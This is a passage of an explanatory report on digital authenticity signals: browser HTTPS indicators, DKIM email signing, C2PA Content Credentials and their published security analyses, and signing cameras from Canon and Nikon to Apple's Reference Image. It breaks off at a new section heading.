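
A positive indicator, such as the padlock that browsers showed beside the address of an HTTPS site, appears when a check succeeds, while a warning appears when the check fails or there is nothing to check. A positive indicator protects people only if they notice when it is missing.

Google's researchers tested whether people do notice, using extended validation (EV) certificates for websites, which require a stricter identity check, as they do in code signing. Chrome displayed the certified company's legal name next to the address. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of installations in each group. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) found almost no difference in behavior. For every 100 visits to pages with EV certificates, users submitted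 43.49 forms without the name and 43.45 with it. They let Chrome fill in their card details about equally often. The one clear difference was that people who saw the name opened the box of site details more often, on 0.25% of visits instead of 0.02%, possibly because the name was a large target for accidental clicks.

The experiment used genuine sites, where nothing else looked wrong, and a clumsy fake might have prompted more people to look for the company's name. But in a related survey, the researchers showed 1,242 people a PayPal or HSBC login page, sometimes with the wrong country next to the company's name, and at most 8% of any group noticed.

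Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon. Only 11% of participants in Chrome's 2021 research had understood exactly what the padlock meant. Nearly all phishing sites also use HTTPS, according to the post, so they displayed the padlock too. In the slides for their 2019 study, Thompson and colleagues compared marking sites as secure and warning about insecure ones to a car's dashboard, which has a light for "check engine" but none for "engine OK".

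DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, point out that people may overlook even the "Not secure" label, and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS.

Google could do this because such sites had become rare. In a trial the year before, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. At the HTTPS levels of 2015, people would have seen the warnings constantly and learned to click through them.

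### Changing the rules for the whole web

Browser makers also decide which CAs and key types to accept. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3 that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on a CA key of a common type called P-256. Martin (2026) noted in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256.

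About one in four current certificates depends on such a key, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, and CAs and hosting companies will replace them, so most site owners won't notice. American phone carriers, which sign caller ID, can't switch as quickly. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) found P-256 keys in 16 of the 19 root certificates behind caller ID. Every carrier would have to upgrade the systems that sign and check calls before any carrier could rely on a different type of signature.

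HTTPS still has the weakness that any trusted CA can issue a certificate for any site. APNIC's *Ten years of Let’s Encrypt* (2026) describes DigiNotar, a CA whose certificates went to people with no connection to the sites they named. Those certificates let attackers intercept traffic to services such as Gmail. More recently, a researcher reported to Google that the private keys for eight intermediate certificates belonging to the CA eMudhra had leaked. Browser makers can respond by withdrawing trust from the certificates in a software update.

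### How a mail server signs for a whole domain

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) signs email on behalf of a domain instead of a person. An administrator at example.com makes a key pair, puts the private key on the mail server and publishes the public key in the domain's DNS records. When an employee sends a message, the server hashes the text and selected headers, such as the sender and subject, then signs the result and adds the signature to the message. The recipient's mail service looks up the public key and checks the signature before the message reaches the inbox. Neither the employee nor the recipient has to do anything or know that DKIM exists.

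DKIM doesn't involve a CA, because anyone who controls a domain's DNS records can publish a key for it. Most of those records are unsigned, since few domains use DNSSEC. DKIM also has a "relaxed" mode, in which a signature stays valid after common changes in transit, such as altered spacing. A footer added by a mailing list will usually still break the signature.

A valid DKIM signature shows that a server with example.com's key signed the message, but not who wrote it. As with S/MIME, an impostor can validly sign mail from a lookalike address.

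In *A Large-scale and Longitudinal Measurement Study of DKIM Deployment*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that all 24 popular email providers they tested checked DKIM signatures on incoming mail, and most signed outgoing mail. They also found DKIM on at least 28.1% of the million most popular domains. In February 2026, DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* found it on 22.7% of 5.5 million domains and 38.9% of the top 10,000. The company, which sells email monitoring, tried only six common names for the key record and thinks the true overall figure may be 5 to 10 points higher. Domain counts also understate how much mail is signed, because a domain that never sends email counts as much as gmail.com.

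### The rules for bulk senders

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to sign with DKIM and publish a DMARC policy. Google's rule applies to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Microsoft followed with similar requirements for Outlook.com in May 2025. Mail that doesn't comply may go to the spam folder or bounce.

A domain owner publishes a DMARC policy to tell receiving services what to do with messages that seem to come from the domain but fail authentication. A message passes if the domain in its "From" line matches the one authenticated by either a valid DKIM signature or SPF, a published list of servers that may send mail for a domain.

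DMARCguard credits the rules with speeding up adoption. It cites a 2025 survey that found DMARC policies at 93.8% of Fortune 500 companies, whereas its own scan found them on only 30.4% of domains. The rules could explain this gap, because large companies send bulk mail, but large companies also have more security staff. A scan from a single date can't show how much the rules increased adoption. The DKIM counts from 2020 and 2026 can't show it either, because they used different lists of domains and different search methods.

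Many domain owners seem to do only what the bulk-sender rules require. Of the domains with a DMARC policy, 57.9% used the weakest setting, by which owners ask receivers to take no action against failed messages. That setting is enough to comply with the rules. Owners of only 12.8% of all scanned domains asked receivers to quarantine or reject such mail.

Many domains also manage their keys and signatures poorly. In the data from Wang and colleagues, which end in 2020, 84% of domains with DKIM used weak keys, 66.9% shared a key with other domains, and 8.4% had not changed their key in five years. About 94% left important headers out of the signature, so an attacker could alter or add those headers without invalidating it. Signatures from 6,860 domains (0.3%) used an option that limits how much of the text they cover, so an attacker could add text to a genuine message and it would still pass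 the check.

### What HTTPS and DKIM have in common

In both schemes, a few large companies handle the keys for many users. A hosting company or mail provider can write the signing software once and turn it on for millions of customers, who never see a key. With PGP and S/MIME, each user had to manage their own keys. Some DNS hosts have automated DNSSEC signing too, but no browser or resolver penalizes a domain for being unsigned, and most domains still are.

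With HTTPS and DKIM, a business that doesn't adopt the scheme is penalized and can fix the problem itself. A shop that loses customers to a "Not secure" label can get a free certificate the same day, and a newsletter publisher whose mail lands in spam can ask its mailing service to turn on DKIM. Chrome, Gmail and Outlook.com have too many users for either business to ignore.

Signatures in these schemes also only need to last briefly. A browser checks one when it connects, and a mail service checks one when a message arrives, so operators can replace keys often without harming anything people have saved.

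### Can signed media follow HTTPS?

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, argues that the technique that made online banking trustworthy also works for images, video and audio (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a 'solvable problem'*). He wants C2PA signing to become the default. He said people would then be skeptical of an image without it, just as they would "instantly be suspect" of a bank's website that loaded over HTTP. He acknowledged that the creator has to attach the C2PA record in the first place.

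Davi Ottenheimer replied on his security blog, flyingpenguin, in *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*. He argues that the comparison holds only if platforms refuse unsigned content, which would favor institutions and put everyone else under suspicion. He also credits the spread of HTTPS partly to the payment card industry, which threatened to cut off businesses that didn't protect card data, and sees no equivalent pressure on individual creators. Signed footage can still mislead through selective editing or a false caption. Ottenheimer nevertheless wants cameras to use C2PA by default and platforms to show the records.

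Both men overestimate how much people noticed the signs of HTTPS. Bores assumes that a missing secure connection would alarm a bank's customers, and Ottenheimer writes that without a padlock there was "no transaction". Google's research suggests that many people would have typed in their passwords anyway. If signed media is to spread as HTTPS did, platforms will have to step in, as browsers did.

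Contrary to Ottenheimer's claim, platforms would not have to refuse unsigned media. They could put a warning on it, as Chrome does for plain HTTP sites while still letting people continue. But people would see far more warnings than they do in Chrome, where the median is less than one a week. Suppose someone scrolls past 200 photos and videos a day. If 5% were signed, they would see 190 warnings a day, and even if 98% were signed, they would see four. *Reality is losing the deepfake war*, an episode of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, described C2PA's adoption as half-hearted, with many of the necessary companies missing.

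A warning about unsigned media would also be less accurate than Chrome's warning about plain HTTP. Every plain HTTP connection is open to tampering, so Chrome's warning is correct even when the site is legitimate. But most unsigned photographs are genuine, and the lack of a signature doesn't make a photograph easier to fake. A warning would therefore be a guess about where the picture came from, and it would usually mislead viewers.

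Unsigned media is also harder to fix than a website without a certificate. A new certificate covers a site's old pages as well as its new ones, but nobody can add a camera's signature to a photograph taken in 2015. If the owner signed it today, the signature would show only who had it today. Sometimes a platform has removed the original's signature, so the person who posted it would suffer for the platform's mistake. A commenter on flyingpenguin added that web certificates can be short-lived and easy to replace, whereas a photograph may outlast the security of its signature.

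Platforms also have less incentive than browser makers to show warnings. A site that Chrome flags can't easily get its visitors to switch browsers, but a social network that put warnings on most of its users' holiday photos could lose those users to a competitor that didn't.

Some people expect viewers to become suspicious without being shown a warning. Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* predicts that people will eventually assume anything they can't verify came from AI. *Decoder* noted that Instagram head Adam Mosseri has already said people should stop trusting images by default. But until most genuine media is signed, this habit would lead people to dismiss much real footage, including a bystander's unsigned video of a crime.

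DKIM may be a better model than HTTPS. Google and Yahoo began by requiring signatures only from bulk senders, who had technical staff or a mailing service to do the work and who needed access to people's inboxes. A platform could similarly require signed media from advertisers and large publishers but not from ordinary users. That would make it harder to impersonate a news agency, but a fake from an anonymous account would still look like millions of other unsigned posts.

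## How Content Credentials work

C2PA assembled Content Credentials mostly from existing parts. They use the same type of certificate as S/MIME and HTTPS, the same type of timestamp as code signing, and a list of trusted CAs much like a browser's. C2PA (2025) explains that it preferred established technology so that existing systems could adopt the standard easily. The main difference from PGP and S/MIME is that a camera or a company's software normally holds the key and signs, rather than a person.

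### From two projects to one standard

Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote records of how people make and edit images. Around the same time, Microsoft, the BBC and other media organizations began Project Origin, which aimed to let viewers confirm that a news report came from its publisher unaltered. Members of both projects helped found C2PA in February 2021. The coalition writes the standard, and the Initiative promotes it and publishes free software for it.

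Version 1.0 of C2PA's technical standard, *Content Credentials*, came out in December 2021. Its version history describes version 2.0, from January 2024, as a significant departure. Version 2.0 removed the manifest fields that could identify the people and organizations involved in making a file, and introduced a default list of certificate authorities for certificates issued to hardware and software. Creators who want their names in the record now need a separate extension. Later versions fixed publicly known security flaws and added formats such as live video. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026.

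### One image, two manifests

Suppose Ana asks an AI company's image generator for a picture of a flooded street. The company's server makes the picture and then builds a manifest:

1. The server writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One records that the company's software created the picture, and a standard field marks the source as an AI model. The server can also record Ana's prompt.
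2. It hashes the file and puts the hash in another assertion. The hash leaves out the space reserved for the manifest, because inserting the manifest would otherwise change the result.
3. It lists the assertions in a structure called a claim, and signs the claim with the company's private key.
4. It gets a signed timestamp from a timestamping authority and stores it with the signature. It can also ask the CA for a signed statement that the certificate is still good.
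5. It embeds the finished manifest in the image file.

Ana then crops the picture in a photo editor that supports C2PA. Before changing anything, the editor checks the first manifest against the file and notes the result. It then writes a second manifest, which records the crop, names the original picture as an "ingredient" and contains a hash of the new file. The editor signs this manifest with the software maker's key, and the saved file holds both manifests.

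When Ana's friend Ben opens the file in a checker, the checker compares it with the hash in the second manifest, verifies the signature and follows the certificate to a CA on the C2PA Trust List. It also checks the timestamp against a separate list of timestamping authorities. If every check passes, Ben can see that a named company's generator made the picture and that someone cropped it later.

Ben's checker can't compare the first manifest with anything, because the file no longer contains the uncropped picture. As C2PA explains in its guide to the standard, the checker has to rely on what the editor recorded about its own earlier check. Apple (2026) objected to this when it introduced a rival system for iPhone photographs, arguing that a failure at any point in the editing chain can compromise the record in a way the viewer can't detect.

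The record can also have gaps. If Ana crops the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If she then opens and saves the cropped picture in a program that does, the new manifest passes. C2PA holds that the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, even though no manifest records it.

### Getting onto the trust list

Anyone can generate a key and sign a manifest with it, so C2PA keeps a trust list of the certificate authorities whose certificates a checker should accept. A manifest from any other signer can still be intact, but the checker will report the signer as unrecognized.

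C2PA controls entry through its conformance program, which it soft-launched in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The maker of a signing product first enters into a legal agreement with C2PA and submits evidence that the product follows the standard and protects its keys. Once C2PA accepts the product, a listed CA may issue it a signing certificate. The certificate states a security level, so a checker could treat a well-protected camera differently from an ordinary app. Makers of checking software can also apply to the program.

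C2PA maintains its own list of certificate authorities (CAs) because it wants only trusted parties to issue Content Credentials, and the CAs that browsers trust were chosen for a different purpose. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, points out that C2PA has built a technical system for deciding whom to trust, although C2PA says it does not judge whether content is trustworthy.

### Hard and soft bindings

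The hash in Ana's manifest ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file. This is called a hard binding, and every manifest must contain one. Any change to the picture, even harmless resizing, breaks the binding.

A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint that lets software find a lost manifest after someone has altered the file. An invisible watermark hides an identifier in the picture, where software can usually still read it after compression. The identifier leads to a copy of the manifest in an online store called a manifest repository. A fingerprint is a short summary of how the picture looks. Unlike PGP fingerprints, which are each meant to identify exactly one key, visual fingerprints can be the same for two similar pictures, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found by fingerprint.

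Soft bindings are optional, and they work only if somebody has stored the manifest and the checker can find it. C2PA doesn't run a central repository, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how a checker should find the right repository.

### One company's key instead of millions

Ana didn't have to create a key, buy a certificate, copy anything to her phone or prepare for losing her laptop. The AI company's staff did the equivalent work once for all their users, which spares users most of the tasks that PGP's test participants couldn't complete. The staff can also turn signing on for everyone by default. DKIM spread in much the same way.

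The arrangement works because the company uses its signature only to state that its own server made the picture, which it knows without knowing anything about Ana. The manifest doesn't show who asked for the picture or why. To prove that she was the artist, Ana would need the identity extension, and somebody would again have to confirm who she was.

A central key is also a more valuable target, because a thief who copies it can sign any number of pictures as the AI company, while a thief with Ana's S/MIME key can impersonate only Ana. As with stolen code-signing keys, revoking the certificate from the date of the theft also invalidates every picture the company itself signed after that date.

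Central signing covers only the companies that take part, so someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph can use a generator that adds no manifest. Signing genuine photographs still requires putting keys in millions of separate devices, and owners can take the devices apart to try to get at the keys.

### What C2PA says a credential proves

C2PA makes fairly modest claims for Content Credentials. A successful check shows that nobody has altered the manifest, that it belongs to the file, and that the signer's certificate leads to the trust list. It does not show that the statements in the manifest are true, and C2PA calls the technology "not a cure-all for misinformation". In its guide, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has them. Alex Bores, by contrast,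 wants people to doubt any image without credentials.

C2PA's vocabulary can suggest more than its software verifies. A C2PA guide defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. A signed AI picture of a flood that never happened can be authentic in this sense, though most people would take an "authentic" picture of a flood to show a real one. The guide also describes a badge to show users that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". Whitten and Tygar had a similar worry that users would misunderstand PGP's terms "validity" and "trust".

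### The 2026 security analysis

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested whether C2PA meets even its narrower guarantees. The team was mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and included a researcher at the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of checking programs, and version 0.1 of the conformance program. They also built a formal model of the exchanges between signer, timestamping authority and checker, and searched it for ways an attacker could leave the signer and the checker with different information.

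Researchers found two security goals in the C2PA standard. A checker should detect changes to the manifest and changes to the protected part of the file. They added three goals they considered essential for any such system. The signer and the checker should agree on the timestamp, approved checkers should agree with each other, and a checker should detect changes anywhere in the file. They concluded that C2PA met none of the five goals.

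The formal model showed that an attacker can remove a file's timestamp and attach another, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing the signer signs refers to the timestamp. Checkers displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original. An honest timestamping authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should make a file look newer than it is. That would still help someone present an old picture as today's news.

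The finding about revocation is more serious because it affects all five goals. C2PA makes revocation checks optional and allows checkers to make them only by querying the CA online. The coalition chose this to protect privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloadable lists of revoked certificates are more private, because a query lets the CA see which certificate someone is checking. C2PA also recommends that signers store a statement of the certificate's status in the manifest, but a statement from the time of signing can't reflect a theft discovered later.

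In one test, Adobe's checker accepted an AI image signed with a Nikon camera whose certificate Nikon had revoked months earlier, while another approved checker rejected it. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Checkers also gave different results on whether AI had made the same image. The researchers blame missing information, such as the version of the standard that a manifest follows, and rules that leave too many decisions to each program.

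Excluding parts of a file from the hash causes a different problem. C2PA lets a signer exclude data besides the space for the manifest, so that a photographer can later delete a location, for example, without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excluded GPS data. The researchers changed the location in one of its photographs, and an approved checker displayed the false location without detecting the change. They propose additional signatures that would allow deletions without leaving the data unprotected.

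Some signed files also stop passing validation over time. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates are part of the cause. A trusted timestamp is supposed to prevent this, but C2PA doesn't require one, and a signer who skips it can add one later only while the certificate is still valid.

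Golaszewski and colleagues criticize C2PA's conformance program for approving products based largely on what their makers report, without examining how the products behave or reading their source code. C2PA describes the program as a rigorous evaluation. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because C2PA's published security requirements are for products that sign content, and the researchers' main complaint is that C2PA set none for products that check signed content. The researchers also looked at a very early version of the program.

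The four examples of failure in the researchers' summary concern when and where someone took a picture, whose keys a checker should accept, and how long a signature lasts. None involves changing the picture after an honest signer had signed it. That may be good enough for a holiday snapshot, but a news photograph or a piece of evidence often depends on the details involved in these failures, and the researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or court cases.

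Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3, published in January 2026. That version lets signers record in a manifest which version of the standard it follows, which should help with disagreements between checkers, although signers can still leave this out. But it also added excluded ranges to another hashing method. The researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

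### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Signed manifests and watermarks are supposed to back each other up, but software usually checks them separately. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an image can have both a valid manifest that describes ordinary human editing and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Each check succeeds by itself, so a viewer who sees only one result won't know that the other contradicts it.

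A valid signature shows that the manifest hasn't been changed since it was signed, but not that it is complete. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose the use of AI, so a manifest can leave it out and still have a valid signature.

The researchers proposed a check that reads both signals and flags a conflict. It classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. But all the files came from the same 500 AI-generated images, so the test measured whether software could recognize which signals a file carried, not whether it could tell AI images from photographs. The researchers also signed the files with a certificate they had made themselves, so a checker that consulted the C2PA Trust List would not have recognized the signer. A real attacker, however, might get access to a product with a trusted certificate.

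A joint check is still an obvious improvement, and it seems easy for a company that runs both systems. Anyone else would need a checker that can read every major company's watermark. Companies have a reason to restrict access to their detectors, because attackers can use a public one to test their attempts at removing a watermark until one succeeds.

### Microsoft's two routes to high confidence

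Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, studied how much a checker can conclude from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) considered media that a company generates and signs in a secure data center, with databases linking the manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. They listed 60 combinations of results a checker might get, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the company had signed that exact file and that the provenance record was unchanged.

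Those 20 combinations come down to two situations. Either the file contains a valid manifest whose hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. Applied to Ana's original picture, the results look like this:

| What happened to the picture | Manifest in the file | Watermark | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid, hash matches | Not needed | High |
| Someone deleted the manifest but left the picture data alone | Missing | Leads to a stored manifest, hash matches | High |
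| A website shrank the picture and dropped the manifest | Missing | Leads to a stored manifest, hash doesn't match | Low |
| Someone removed both the manifest and the watermark | Missing | Missing | Very low, and only if a fingerprint matches |

The third row is a problem for social media, where resizing is routine. The watermark can suggest where the picture came from, but the checker can't tell whether the website only shrank it or somebody also changed what it shows. Young and colleagues want public tools to show only high-confidence results, or at least to separate them clearly from the rest. Under that rule, recovering a manifest through a watermark would often be of little use to ordinary viewers. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms could add their own manifests when they alter an upload, which would restore a matching hash.

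High confidence also depends on where the signing happens. Young and colleagues think a conventional offline camera can't achieve it unless the maker builds a secure area into the hardware to protect the keys. They expect attackers with a government's resources to defeat even the best versions of all three methods used together.

Young and colleagues were particularly concerned about what they call reversal attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Suppose someone wants to discredit a genuine photograph of police beating a protester. They use an AI tool to erase some litter in the corner, and the tool correctly signs a manifest stating that AI modified the picture. A crude checker then labels the photograph as AI-modified, and people dismiss it, even though every signature is valid and every statement is true. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers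 the original picture and marking the area that changed, so they can see that the edit was trivial.

An attacker can also add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph. The joint check that Nemecek and colleagues propose would flag the conflict but would not show which signal was false. An attacker with a stolen certificate can sign an AI picture as a camera photograph. A checker can detect this only if someone has reported the theft and the checker looks for revoked certificates, a step C2PA leaves optional.

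### Who signs today

Several large companies now sign content by default or offer signing as an option. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company would combine Content Credentials with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. According to an OpenAI help page, images from ChatGPT and the company's API carry both, but its audio carries only the watermark. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for signals the company associates with its own products, so it can return no result for an image from another company's generator. Adobe's Photoshop supports manifests, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* lists Google's Pixel 10 and a professional Sony video camera among the previous year's additions.

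The total is harder to establish. C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had working applications of Content Credentials. But the Initiative gives the same figure for its whole membership, and an organization can join without signing anything. C2PA itself had just over 300 members a few months earlier. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues that found only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels. None of these figures measures the share of content that is signed, because they count members or generators regardless of how much content each produces.

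Governments have begun to sign content too. On October 6, 2026, the UK government announced a trial of several weeks on some of its digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* invites the public, journalists and fact-checkers to confirm that a file came from an official source. They must check the file in a separate tool such as Adobe's Inspect, which had accepted the revoked Nikon certificate. The tool can show only what the signing software recorded, although the announcement promises that it will reveal whether someone edited the content or used AI to make it.

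## Cameras that sign their photographs

An AI company can keep its signing key on a guarded server, but a camera maker has to put a key in every camera it sells, so anyone who wants the key can buy a camera and take it apart. The signature also certifies only the data that reached the camera's processor, and that data could be the same whether the camera was pointed at a flooded street or at a good picture of one.

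### Friedman's 1993 design

*Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images* (Friedman, 1993), a NASA patent application, addressed both problems. Each camera would have its own private key inside a processor whose memory nobody could read after it left the factory. The camera would sign each picture and save the signature as a separate file, which the owner would have to keep with the picture. The maker would print the public key on the camera's body as its serial number and publish it in a list, so that anyone could check a photograph with free software and without a CA.

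Friedman saw a small possibility that a determined attacker could crack a camera's key, given enough time. If each camera had a separate key, the attacker could forge pictures only from that camera. He also suggested that makers destroy their copies of the private keys so that nobody could steal them from the factory.

He thought it reasonable to expect that publishers would one day authenticate every electronic image before using it. But he acknowledged that people could always lie with an unaltered photograph, for example by giving it a misleading caption.

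### Photographing a screen

A forger can use a signing camera to photograph an AI picture of a flooded street on a sharp monitor, without stealing a key or altering a file. C2PA gives a similar example of a camera pointed at a television.

Friedman's camera would add a colored border to each picture with details such as the time, aperture and focusing distance. If a picture of a whole street had a focusing distance of 60 centimeters, a careful viewer would suspect that it was a photograph of a photograph. A forger could get around this by projecting the picture onto a distant wall and photographing the projection.

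Sony now sells a more direct test. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its cameras record information that helps show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. That makes the monitor trick harder, but it doesn't establish that an event took place. A scene staged with actors also has depth, and the subject of an honest photograph can be flat if it is a poster. Sony warns that its reports cover how a photo was made, not whether it shows what someone claims.

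### One key for every camera of a model

In the 2000s, Canon and Nikon both sold signing systems for their more expensive cameras. Canon's system used a secret key to calculate a code from each picture. The Associated Press used the system, and investigators could use it to check photographs for court. Friedman had wanted everyone to have free checking software, but Canon's customers needed a smart card and special software from the company to check their pictures.

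In 2010, Computerworld reported that Dmitry Sklyarov of Elcomsoft, a Russian security company, had extracted the keys of ten Canon models from the cameras' memory. Elcomsoft published a picture of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon that passed Canon's check. Elcomsoft said Canon could not repair the existing cameras, but future models could do the calculation inside a chip that never reveals the key.

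Nikon's system failed in April 2011. Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, announced that Elcomsoft had also extracted Nikon's private key and signed forged pictures that Nikon's own software accepted. The flaw affected nine camera models. Nikon used RSA signatures but stored the key where an attacker could extract it. Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, said Canon's system was just as bad and noted that he had co-written a paper 15 years earlier on limiting the damage from a stolen key.

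The damage was so wide because the cameras shared keys. Canon used one key for every camera of a model, and Katalov wrote that the stolen Nikon key invalidated signatures from all of Nikon's current signing models. In a hypothetical case, a company sells 200,000 cameras of one model, each camera takes 5,000 signed photographs, and a thief extracts the key from one of them. If all the cameras share that key, a forgery could have come from any of them, and revoking the key discredits a billion photographs. If each camera has its own key, as Friedman had proposed, revoking the stolen key discredits only the 5,000 photographs from that camera.

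Elcomsoft sells password-recovery software and benefits from publicity, but anyone with the camera makers' verification software could test its forgeries. Katalov complained that Canon had changed nothing six months after the discovery and that Nikon had sent only a standard reply telling customers to contact their dealer. He suspected that Nikon would decide fixing the flaw was not worth the effort.

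### The return of signing cameras

Camera makers tried again with C2PA. Leica's M11-P, from 2023, has a dedicated signing chip. According to The Phoblographer, most other makers instead add signing through a software update and may charge for it or require registration.

This time, news agencies tested the equipment before or around its release. Agence France-Presse (AFP) tried a prototype Nikon camera and validated the result, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*. Canon (2026) reported in May that Reuters had tested its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II and found that they could reliably generate signed provenance data. Canon also announced a system for news organizations that would start in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and lets a newsroom check a picture's history before publication.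 Canon cautions that the time of capture comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong. A trusted timestamp added later shows only that the picture existed by then.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon joined C2PA in 2021 and launched its Authenticity Service on August 27, 2025, with a software update for one camera, the Z6III. Photographers had to register with Nikon's cloud service, request a certificate, and load it onto the camera.

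Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack discovered that his Z6III would sign a picture taken by another camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* traced the fault to a mode that combines several exposures and accepted unsigned pictures among them. Horshack got a correct signature without extracting the key or breaking the cryptography, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it.

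Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Horshack later got his camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. He did this without photographing a screen, so a test for flat subjects would not have caught it.

Later that month, Nikon told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company apologized to early adopters and told them they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance. Any camera with a certificate could have signed forgeries, so photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their credentials.

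Even then, forged pictures kept passing verification. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explained that the suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing if its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud. Revocation should have invalidated those signatures, but the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his forged pictures failed, and he asked the developers of c2patool, a free checker, to make it the default. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that an approved checker still accepted a forged Nikon image.

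Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and its response was better than in 2011. But fixing the camera would not have fixed the checking software, which other organizations wrote. heise online's *Photo news*, a German column, proposed that members of the Content Authenticity Initiative examine each other's new camera software for such gaps, even though they compete. In August 2026, a year after the launch, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* noted that the service was still disabled.

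### Phones

Professional cameras take only a small share of the world's photographs, so most photographs will go unsigned unless phones sign them. Samsung began in 2025 by signing only pictures made or edited with its AI tools. Such a signature can reveal an AI edit, but an ordinary photograph of a real event has no signature to help show that it is authentic.

Google signs ordinary photographs too. Particle.news' *Pixel 10 Embeds C2PA Content Credentials to Prove Photos’ Origins* reports that the Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG automatically and that Google Photos records later edits, whether or not they involve AI. The phone keeps its keys in tamper-resistant hardware, which Microsoft's researchers consider essential for an offline camera. It can also add a trusted timestamp without a network connection. Google (2025) recommends the credentials for identifying AI-generated media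 and suggests combining them with watermarks.

Apple decided against C2PA. In September 2026 it introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, quotes a starting price of $1,199. Taking a verified picture involves four steps:

1. The owner turns on Reference mode, and the camera sensor restarts in a state that prevents its software from changing any pixels.
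2. The sensor signs the raw data with its own private key, which it generated in the factory and never releases. A separate security chip signs details such as the zoom setting.
3. The phone adds two signed timestamps, one from before the picture and one from after it.
4. If the owner wants a finished picture, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers. They check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable image and sign it with Apple's key.

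Tsai didn't understand why the phone had to upload anything. Apple explains that raw sensor data needs a lot of processing before anyone can view it, and that an attacker who controlled the phone could alter the picture in the process. Signing at the sensor also protects against something like the Nikon flaw, because a picture from another camera would lack the sensor's signature.

The two timestamps replace the camera's clock. An iPhone requests a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average. If the last one before a picture came at 2:02 and the next came at 2:11, the picture was taken between those times. If the phone was offline all day, the timestamps show only that the picture was taken that day.

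None of this stops someone from photographing a monitor, because the light from the monitor reaches a genuine sensor. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, reports that Apple also uses a private AI model to judge whether the raw data looks as if it came from one of its sensors. He adds that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether this analysis looks for photographed screens, as specialist camera apps have done for some time. Developers discussing the system online raised the same trick, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

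Gregory works for WITNESS, a human rights group that began building tools for verifiable photographs about 15 years ago, and he has helped C2PA study the harm its standard might cause. Apple briefed him before the launch. He still considers Apple's capture method the most reliable way so far to show that a photograph depicts reality.

### Keys that identify the photographer

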